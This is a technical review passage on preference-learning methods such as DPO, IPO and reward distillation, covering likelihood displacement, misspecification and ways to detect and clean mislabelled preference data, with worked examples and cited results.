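One possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on meaningless rewards makes Qwen retrieve memorised answers. This would also explain why the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

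The training algorithm may also favour what the model already does. GRPO usually clips large updates, and some researchers argue that clipping strengthens Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. It also notes that Qwen-Math is highly sensitive to prompt format. If an unfamiliar format lowers the starting score, learning to put the answer in the right place can look like better mathematics.

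*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the effect of training on a reward depends on both the starting model and the prompt. Its experiments trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction can apparently bring out useful behaviour that random updates sometimes reinforce. Two checkpoints trained on identical answers and rewards also changed by different amounts.

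These explanations are compatible, and nobody has settled how much each contributes. For now, a rise in benchmark scores is poor evidence that a grader is accurate. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers also train with random rewards for comparison, use more than one model family, and test on problems published after the models' training data were collected.

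## Which failures remain when the data are clean?

DPO can make a model worse even when every label is right and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If the network cannot express the true reward, training may favour the wrong response. Training can also lower the probability of good responses along with bad ones, and having one label per pair does not limit how far these probabilities fall. A developer who blames the labels may pay for new ones and still see the same failures.

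### Rewards that a policy cannot express

DPO's derivation assumes that a policy can give any response any probability. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so some combinations of probabilities are out of reach, and so are the implicit rewards that go with them. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO learns in that case from unlimited labels. Among the implicit rewards that the network can express, DPO picks the one that minimises

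sum over pairs of n(a, b) · KL(p_true ‖ p_implicit).

Here n(a, b) is the number of times raters compared responses a and b, p_true is the true chance that they prefer a, and p_implicit is the chance given by the implicit reward. If the network can express the true reward, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO leaves errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, giving the most weight to the pairs that raters compared most often.

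Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so θ is its only parameter. At θ = 0 each response has a probability of one third, and the expected reward is 2.000. Raising θ moves probability from response 2, which has the highest reward, to response 1. No value of θ makes responses 1 and 2 both more likely than response 3.

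Suppose that almost all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Raters correctly prefer response 1, and 73% of the labels favour it. The implicit reward of response 1 exceeds that of response 3 by βθ, so DPO sets βθ to the true difference in reward, 1. At β = 10, θ is 0.1. The probability of the best response falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, and the expected reward falls to 1.968. If the policy could take any probabilities, the best response would have had a probability of 36.7% at the same β.

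The table shows how DPO's optimum changes at β = 10 when raters compare other pairs. The last column subtracts the KL penalty to give the quantity that RLHF maximises.

| Most common comparison | θ | Best response | Expected reward | After KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.1 | 30.1% | 1.968 | 1.935 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.2 | 40.2% | 2.073 | 1.941 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 35.0% | 2.017 | 2.009 |
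| All equally common | −0.043 | 34.8% | 2.014 | 2.008 |

The unchanged model would score 2.000 in the last column, so DPO does worse than no training in the first two rows. RLHF with the true reward would choose a θ of about −0.05 regardless of which pairs raters had compared. The declines under DPO look small because β is high. At β = 1, training on comparisons of responses 1 and 3 would cut the probability of the best response to 9% and the expected reward to 1.85.

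It is unclear how much this conflict matters for a language model with billions of parameters, which can usually fit every pair in its training set. The conflict is more likely to appear on new prompts or when developers train only a small part of the network.

### Adding offsets to the implicit reward

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives every response in the dataset an adjustable offset and adds it to the implicit reward in DPO's loss. A penalty restricts the offsets to those that would leave RLHF's optimal policy unchanged, at least close to the reference policy. In the three-response example, responses 1 and 2 must therefore have the same offset. With θ = −0.05 and an offset of 1.5 on both, the total rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the gaps between them equal those between the true rewards. AuxDPO can then fit all three pairs at once, so how often raters compare each pair no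 longer matters, as long as they compare every pair sometimes.

Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with four losses and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers subjects from law to chemistry. One of the losses, DPOP, is a version of DPO that penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability. The model scored 25.37% before fine-tuning.

| Preference data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
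|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.06 | 31.73 | 32.64 | 39.26 |
| MMLU-Pro questions | 46.60 | 47.17 | 48.25 | 51.95 |

AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when both methods trained only the last block of a small model, or a small adapter inside it. A remedy for limited capacity should help in those cases.

The results for full fine-tuning are harder to explain. If a model has many more trainable parameters than the dataset has responses, usually only zero offsets satisfy the restriction exactly, so AuxDPO becomes DPO. For large models, the implementation relaxes the restriction to a soft penalty on each batch and keeps the offsets from becoming zero. The gains may therefore come partly from something else, such as offsets that absorb the quirks of individual labels.

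### When a separate reward model does better

Limited capacity can also hurt RLHF, but in the reward model rather than the policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO with unlimited data. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy model cannot express the ideal policy, RLHF still finds the best policy available, while DPO may not. DPO has the advantage when the policy model is flexible and the reward model is too simple. Small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model gave results consistent with this. RLHF did better when the researchers froze the first half of the policy model's layers, and a version of DPO that samples new responses during training did better when they weakened the reward model.

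With limited data, DPO has a harder task than reward modelling, even when both the policy and the reward model are large enough. A policy writes one token at a time, so its first token must already reflect how good the likely continuations are, whereas a reward model scores a finished response. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. An explicit reward model can use this sparsity, so its error shrinks like k · log(d)/n for n pairs, while DPO's shrinks like d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000. However, the k · log(d)/n rate requires an estimator that is hard to compute, and the guarantee for a practical one is weaker.

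They also trained both kinds of model on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs of real safety data, and explicit reward learning did better as the data shrank. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also starts from the observation that implicit reward models often generalise worse than explicit ones.

### How the chosen response loses probability

As Cho and colleagues' experiment showed, DPO's loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, but they call it catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

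A toy model with three possible answers shows how that can happen. Its internal state is a single number, h. It scores "No" at −h, "Never" at −1.2h and "Yes" at h, and each answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. At h = −1, the model answers "No" 42% of the time, "Never" 52% and "Yes" 6%. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" raises h, because the score of "No" minus the score of "Never" is 0.2h. At h = 1, the model ranks "No" above "Never", as intended, but answers "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" only 11%.

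The problem arises because "No" and "Never" are so similar. To widen their margin by 1, h has to rise by 5, and every increase also favours "Yes". Training the same model to prefer "No" to "Yes" would lower h by only 0.5 for the same change in margin. "No" would stay at about 42%, and "Yes" would fall from 6% to 2%. Real networks represent tokens with long vectors, but a DPO step still pushes the internal state along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. Whatever the two vectors share cancels out, and the remainder can point towards words with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

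In 2024, Razin and colleagues trained real models, each on one prompt with one-word answers, and found that the preferred answer could become less likely. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the main gainers. A large fall is not always harmful. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to versions of "Yes" with different spacing or capitals.

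For longer responses, they derive a similarity score from the network's internal vectors. Let S_w be the sum of those vectors over the tokens of the chosen response, and S_l the same for the rejected one. The score is

S_w · S_l − |S_w|².

When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these drops in probability. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often longer than the chosen one. This is because nearly all of the internal vectors point in broadly similar directions, so extra tokens in the rejected response increase the score's first term.

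Kim and colleagues suggest a related cause. They had found that a training step on one response also affects others with a similar meaning, so lowering the probability of a rejected response may also lower the probability of a similar chosen one.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

Displacement did its clearest practical harm when Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were always preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model picked the preferred response when both were the same type. The models were already fairly cautious, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts.

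After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates also fell on held-out prompts, even though no preference pair ranked an unsafe answer above a refusal. Training lowered the probability of the chosen refusals, and some of that probability shifted to answers that complied with the prompts.

Two changes prevented the fall in refusals. One added supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses to the loss. The other kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, and it raised the refusal rate further. Pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low scores, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only such pairs. DPO also worked properly on human-labelled responses from many different models.

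Displacement may often be harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has improved many models. But it is probably one reason why Geng and colleagues' pairs from the 72B and 32B Qwen models made Tülu worse, since the excellent chosen responses in that experiment became less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for DPO to push both responses' probabilities towards zero, and investigates which replacements for the KL divergence prevent it.

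### Margins without a limit

With one label per pair, DPO's optimal margin is infinite. Fisch and colleagues show that if no response appears in more than one pair, a policy minimises DPO's loss when it gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every chosen response any probability above zero, even one in a billion.

Even with clean data, preference training can make the chosen response less likely. Suppose a model ignores word order and picks each word independently from "the", "cat", "sat", "down" and "there", all equally likely at first. It is trained to prefer "the cat sat down" to "the cat sat there". The sentences differ in one word, so training raises the score of "down", lowers that of "there" by the same amount, and doesn't change the other scores. The chosen sentence's probability first rises from 0.16% to 0.22%, then falls as "down" takes probability from the other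 words in the sentence. By the time the margin (the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities) reaches 6, the chosen sentence's probability is 0.007%, and the model writes "down down down down" 57% of the time.

A real language model uses context and would not fail so crudely, but the example shows why stopping training early is only a partial remedy. The probability of a chosen response falls fastest when the rejected response is similar to it. If a developer stops early enough to protect those chosen responses, the model may still have much to learn from pairs whose responses are clearly different.

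### A fixed target or a learned one

The simplest way to keep margins finite is to give them a target. IPO, the method that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced, replaces DPO's loss with

IPO loss = (trained margin − reference margin − 1/(2τ))².

Here τ sets the strength of regularisation, like β in DPO. In the A/B example with a single label for A, IPO stops raising A's probability at 40% when τ = 0.5 and at 97% when τ = 0.1. The developer can therefore control the distance from the reference policy even if the labels are unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this only on problems with three or four possible responses. In those tests, DPO drove the probability of a response that never won to zero at every setting, and IPO did not.

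A fixed target has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues point out that a policy that reaches the target exactly still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference margin was below −1/(2τ). At τ = 0.5 that threshold is −1, so the A/B policy stops while still ranking B above A. IPO also sets the same target for narrow and overwhelming preferences.

Adding a correct label can weaken a preference that IPO has learned. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and the reference policy gives all three the same probability. IPO then puts A ahead of C by twice the target lead for a labelled pair. Fisch and colleagues show that adding a correct label for A over C reduces this lead to 1.33 times the target, because the squared loss penalises any excess over it.

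IPO does not prevent displacement either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO's loss limits the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, but not how far each probability moves from the reference policy. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with both IPO and DPO.

Fisch and colleagues' alternative, reward distillation, takes a separate target for each pair from a reward model r:

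distillation loss = ([r(y_1) − r(y_2)] − [r̂(y_1) − r̂(y_2)])².

Distillation trains the policy so that the difference in implicit reward, r̂, between two responses matches the difference in the reward model's scores. A close pair therefore gets a small margin and a clear one a large margin. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.5, A's probability is 65%, as in RLHF. IPO amounts to distillation from a crude reward model that gives every chosen response the same lead. Distillation can use pairs without labels, and it has the same optimum as RLHF if the pairs cover every possible response. A real dataset covers very few of them, and distillation still constrains only the differences between responses, so it cannot rule out displacement.

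The quality of the reward model now limits the result. To guard against a bad reward model, Fisch and colleagues also train several and, on each batch, match the policy to whichever one fits it best. They add a penalty for giving low probability to responses that are likely under the reference policy.

They tested these methods with PaLM 2-XS on 30,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. An "oracle" reward model supplied every label and later graded the results, so no label was wrong by its standard. The researchers varied only which pairs were selected, so that the longer summary was preferred in 20% to 80% of them. When the longer summary was preferred in half the pairs or fewer, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and an ensemble of five reward models with different length biases generally did best. When it was preferred in more than 60%, a single distilled reward model did best.

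Distillation helped much less on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where nobody had skewed the selection. The ensemble version won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. With a single reward model, distillation and DPO won 48.2% each. Finite targets alone made no measurable difference, perhaps because a well-chosen β and stopping point had already kept DPO's margins from growing too large. This fits the near-equal scores of DPO and IPO in the tuned comparison by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues.

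### Telling a faulty method from faulty data

During training, it is most useful to record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately. If both fall while the margin grows, displacement is under way, whether or not the labels are right. Reading the model's new answers helps to show whether the displacement matters. A model that has learned from bad labels or weak chosen responses should produce answers that resemble the responses it was trained to prefer. Answers that resemble neither response in the pairs, such as compliance after training on pairs of refusals, suggest that the training method is the cause.

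A developer can also train an explicit reward model on the same pairs, then test it and DPO's implicit reward on a small set of comparisons with trusted labels. If only the explicit model does well, the training labels contain enough information and DPO is failing to use it. If both do badly, the data are more likely to be the cause. The trusted labels must come from a better source than the training labels, because a reward model that has learned the raters' bias will do well on a test whose labels share that bias.

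One way to test for limited capacity is to change how often each kind of comparison appears without changing any labels. If the network can express the true reward, this should make little difference. If the trained model's preferences reverse, or if the problem disappears when more of the network is trainable, the labels are probably not at fault. A decline at later checkpoints is much less informative, because it can result either from margins growing without limit on correct labels or from memorised labelling errors.

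Some failures need both a weakness in the data and a weakness in the method. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, found that the two responses have equal scores in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. DPO should give truly tied responses equal implicit rewards, but if one response is labelled the winner, it keeps widening the margin between them. Two equally good answers may also be similar in content, which makes displacement more likely. Nath and colleagues also point out that if raters mostly compare two of three responses, the third one's reward may be badly wrong even though the other two are accurate.

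*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs may still hold useful information that a margin-based loss handles badly, so dropping near-ties, the obvious response, could discard it. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues got similar results when they chose at random between two responses of the same type instead of using a reward model, so more careful labels would probably not have helped.

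## How can poor responses and labels be found before training?

Developers can look for bad labels and responses by comparing them with a second opinion, which may come from another rater, an expert or a model. The comparison misses mistakes that the second opinion repeats. Automatic cleaning based on such opinions is unreliable. In a 2025 benchmark, 30 of 52 cleaned datasets produced a model with a lower average reward than the raw data did.

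| Check | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters label the same pairs | Careless, independent errors | Biases that both raters share |
| Experts relabel a sample | Ordinary raters' shared mistakes, pairs of two bad responses | Which labels outside the sample are wrong |
| Several reward models score each pair | Labels that most of the models dispute | Biases common to the models |
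| People compare reference responses with the model's answers, blind | Whether the references still beat the model | Errors in pairs outside the sample |
| Reference margins | Pairs that the reference policy ranks the other way | Whether the label or the policy is at fault |

### From agreement to a flip rate

Suppose two raters label the same pairs and each errs independently at rate ε. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

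agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε², which gives ε = [1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2.

If they agree on 68% of pairs, ε is 20%. With only 200 pairs, sampling error alone means the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 61.5% to 74.5%, and ε from 15% to 26%.

At ε = 20%, both raters are wrong on 4% of pairs, which is 6% of the pairs they agree on. Keeping only the pairs they agree on therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 6% but discards about a third of the data. Adding a third rater and taking the majority label keeps every pair, with an error rate of about 10%.

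*Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) cites 63.0% agreement in earlier instruction-tuning work, which would imply a flip rate of 24.5%. Its own crowdworkers agreed on 57.3% of comparisons, but they could also answer "equal", so the two-answer formula doesn't apply to that figure.

When raters share a bias, the formula underestimates their error rate. Suppose a bias toward long answers leads each rater to pick the worse response 90% of the time on 15% of pairs, and each errs 10% of the time on the rest. The raters agree on 82% of pairs in each group, so the formula gives ε = 10%, but the real error rate is 22%. Raters who work under the same conditions could also share errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how changes in a rater's state during annotation might systematically distort labels.

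Real disagreement between raters makes the estimated flip rate too high. In the A/B example, 73% of raters prefer A and nobody makes a mistake. Two raters then agree 61% of the time, and the formula gives a flip rate of 27%, which is the share of raters who prefer B.

### Relabelling a sample

Several audits have examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) counts more than 200 models trained on it and criticises both its quality and its conception of harmlessness.

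In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 of the dataset's pairs. The annotators could pick a winner or answer "both are good" or "both are bad". By majority vote, the rejected response was better in 25% of pairs, and both responses were bad in another 25%. With only 160 pairs, the true value of the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 32%. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

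In one clearly mislabelled example, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other suggestions. The chosen response offered to invent a board game, while the rejected one suggested dancing, a hike or cooking together.

Disagreement among the annotators was a poor guide to labelling mistakes. When Yeh and colleagues examined the pairs with low agreement, they traced only 2% of the disagreements to mislabelling. Most came from subjective questions (28%), different criteria (29%) or different thresholds for the same criterion (37%). A developer who sends only disputed pairs to an expert will therefore mostly find differences in judgement.

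A separate problem is that both responses in a pair can be bad. The original raters had to choose one, and DPO then trains the model towards it, even if they correctly chose the better of the two. In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators checked the chosen responses to 50 questions from HH-RLHF and found more than 40% of them factually wrong.

Grading each response as well as comparing the pair helps to detect both poor responses and wrong labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a pair as an annotation error if the chosen response has a lower grade than the rejected one, and distinguishes such errors from subjective disagreement. Low grades for both responses would identify a poor pair even when its label is right.

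### Four error rates for one dataset

Models can check every pair, but the number of errors they find depends heavily on the method. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the HH-RLHF labels, then finding the pairs where the model scored the rejected response above the chosen one. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, which flags labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge randomly selected pairs, each alongside a pair with a similar prompt.

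| Check on HH-RLHF | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Three laboratory members, 160 pairs | 25% |
| Reward model trained on the same labels | 25% |
| Cleanlab | 39% |
| Gemini, 1,490 random pairs | 15% |

The Cleanlab figure is probably inflated. It covers 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so the tool apparently scored each response separately. It could therefore flag a bad response as mislabelled even if the label correctly ranked that response above a worse one.

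The same tool flagged 48% of SHP, another dataset with human labels, but only 6% of UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model. UltraFeedback's labels aren't necessarily better, because a classifier can easily learn a consistent bias, and its predictions then match the biased labels.

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge each HH-RLHF pair four times. They set aside pairs on which its verdicts split two to two, pairs with a toxic chosen response, and pairs with an empty or duplicated response. A simple script can find the empty and duplicated responses. Repeated verdicts from one model show how consistent it is, but they all share its biases.

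They then tested public reward models on the cleaned test sets. Starling-34B agreed with the new labels on 80% of the basic helpfulness pairs, and Beaver-7B on only 25%. Beaver's score was well below chance because it preferred the response GPT-4 had rejected in most pairs, so it would have been a very poor filter for this data. Starling's score may overstate its accuracy, because its training feedback also came from an AI.

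### Comparing a pair with its neighbours

A wrong label can look plausible until it is set beside similar cases. The audit by Song and colleagues uses this idea:

1. For each pair, find the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
2. Show a language model both responses and record the probability it gives to the raters' choice.
3. Repeat this with each neighbour, including its label, as a worked example in the prompt.
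4. Flag pairs for which the examples change the probability unusually, in either direction, compared with the changes for neighbouring pairs.
5. Have Gemini compare each flagged pair with the neighbour that lowered the probability most, and decide which labels are wrong.

Gemini judged the flagged pair's label to be wrong in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for random pairs. On HelpSteer2, where raters grade single responses, Gemini confirmed 18 contradictions among the 70 candidates the method selected and 4 among 70 random ones.

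The method finds roughly 11% of the wrong labels, assuming that 14.9% of all 160,800 labels are wrong by Gemini's standard. That would make about 24,000 wrong labels, of which the flagged pairs contain 2,750. Simpler filters that score each pair in isolation missed over 99% of the pairs whose labels looked unusual only when the model was also given their neighbours. This is partly by construction, because those filters select labels that seem unlikely on their own.

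Model judges also disagree about which labels are wrong. On the test set, Gemini confirmed 191 labels as wrong. At least one of two other models, from Anthropic and Meta, agreed on 118 of them, and both agreed on 38.

### Checks that involve the model being trained

A small blind comparison of reference responses with the model's own answers can show which are better if the difference is large, but not if it is small. If the references win 60 of 100 comparisons, their true win rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Including a "both are bad" option would also show how often neither response is worth imitating.

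Reference margins can be computed without raters, in one pass of the reference policy over the data. Using only pairs whose two responses are similar in length removes most of the effect of length, so the strongly negative margins that remain mainly indicate wrong labels or a weak reference policy. This check misses wrong labels on pairs with ordinary margins.

Another option is to do a short trial run and flag pairs with a high DPO loss. Liang and colleagues prove that this can fail on pairs where raters are closely divided. If 30% of labels are flipped and raters split 60 to 40 on both a clean pair and a flipped pair, the flipped pair is guaranteed to have the higher loss only if the model's predicted preferences are within 4 percentage points of their optimum. A model partway through training is unlikely to be that accurate.

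Developers can also choose better responses before paying for labels. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, sampled up to 128 answers per prompt and labelled only two, chosen to be typical of the samples but different from each other. A reward model supplied the labels in place of human raters. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its original version in 60.3% of comparisons, against 57.1% with two random answers and the same number of labels. Choosing the two most typical answers, regardless of diversity, gave 55.3%. Typical answers may be near-duplicates, which give a rater little to compare, and they can share the model's usual mistakes.

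### Remove the pair or reverse the label?

Whether it is better to remove a suspect pair or reverse its label depends on how often the filter is right. Suppose 20 of 100 labels are wrong, and a filter flags 25 pairs, of which 15 are wrong. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 75 pairs with 5 errors. Reversing their labels leaves 100 pairs with 15 errors: the 5 that the filter missed and 10 that were correct before the reversal.

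If labels are wrong at random at a rate ε, the number of pairs needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so n noisy pairs are worth about n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. By that measure, the raw data are worth 36 clean pairs, the data with flagged labels reversed are worth 49, and the data with flagged pairs removed are worth 56. With the other 75 pairs unchanged, reversal would work better than removal once more than about 70% of the flagged labels were wrong.

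*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Some relied on GPT-4o's scores, some on reward models, and some on simple measures such as prompt complexity. The main experiments trained Llama 3 8B with DPO. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the trained model's answers.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
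|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep about 6,000 complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Five of the filters came in two versions, one that removed the flagged pairs and one that reversed their labels. Removal scored higher in 16 of 20 comparisons. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged, they found that many had a poor prompt, which reversing the label does not fix. Examples include a bare greeting and a request to describe products without any product data.

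Removal by majority vote was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. It also helped in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training loss, including all four with robust DPO, so cleaning still helped when the loss was designed for noisy labels. Results varied more across five base models. The method improved all five on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only three on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2.

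The benchmark also reports how often GPT-4o rated answers from the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as those from the model trained on uncleaned data. This measure is too generous because it counts ties as successes. On UltraFeedback, the rate was at least 58% for all 13 cleaning methods, although the average reward fell for ten of them.

Some of the gains may come from training on less data. Keeping 6,000 complex prompts out of 160,800 pairs improved the HH-RLHF score, and a single pass over a smaller dataset takes fewer training steps. None of the 13 methods removes pairs at random, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of training on less data from the benefit of better labels.

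There is also evidence that reversing suspect labels helps. *RLTHF* found that reversing the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a reward model disputed raised DPO's win rate over the supervised fine-tuned model from 51.0% to 55.7%. On Reddit summaries, reversing 20% of labels raised it from 59.4% to 60.2%. But in the benchmark, a similar filter that reversed the labels with the smallest reward gaps lowered the HH-RLHF score from 6.00 to 5.25. The two experiments used different models and evaluations, and no published work explains why their results conflict.

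Reversing a label is safer after confirming that it is wrong. Song and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on four versions of HH-RLHF and measured how often its implicit reward matched the test labels. The last column covers 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed.

| Training data | Original test labels | Reversed test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 68.5% | 69.0% |
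| Confirmed errors removed | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| All flagged pairs removed, without Gemini | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| Confirmed errors reversed, or removed if both responses were faulty | 69.0% | 70.4% |

These gains are small. The largest in the last column is five test pairs, and each row is a single run. In a follow-up that repeated only the last part of training with five random seeds, every model trained on the corrected labels did better on the reversed pairs than every model trained on the uncleaned labels.

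### How cleaning can make data worse

A filter can lower the error rate and still add a bias. Suppose the longer response is better in half of 100 pairs and the shorter one is better in the other half, and raters mislabel 20% of each half. They have then chosen the longer response in 50 pairs. A filter removes every pair in which a reward model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. The model always scores the better response higher when it is the longer one, but only half the time when it is the shorter one. The filter leaves 65 pairs, 5 of them mislabelled, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 8%. But the longer response is now the chosen one in 69% of pairs, and DPO will learn a preference for length that the raw labels did not contain.

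Filters also tend to discard hard cases. *RLTHF* notes that wrong labels and difficult comparisons are mixed together in the reward model's scores, so a threshold that catches wrong labels will also catch many difficult comparisons. In the audit of neighbouring pairs, 8,344 pairs were removed without Gemini's help, and Gemini had judged 4,969 of them consistent.

Minority preferences are at risk for the same reason. In the A/B example, removing every label that contradicts the majority turns a 73% preference into a unanimous one, so DPO pushes B's probability towards zero. Song and colleagues keep the 1.5% of prompts with the fewest close neighbours, which protects rare topics but not unusual opinions on common topics.

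Removing raters instead of pairs can also change the overall preferences in the data. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dropped the most inconsistent raters in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Inconsistent raters evidently lean in a particular direction, so their errors do not average out. But the shift alone doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency test while answering a different question from the one asked.

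Evaluation becomes circular when the same judge cleans the data and scores the result. In the benchmark, GPT-4o did both with the same prompt. This gave its filter no obvious advantage, since the reward-model committee usually did better. However, one of the reward models used to double-check the results belongs to the same series as a committee member. Yeh and Li also acknowledge that their benchmark cannot measure how many bad pairs each filter missed or how many good ones it removed, because nobody knows the correct labels.

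Developers could test a filter on their own data by having people who had no part in the cleaning carefully label a few hundred pairs. These labels would show how many errors the filter catches and how many sound pairs it discards. Developers could also compare a model trained on the filtered data with one trained after deleting the same number of pairs at random, which would show whether the filter's choices matter.
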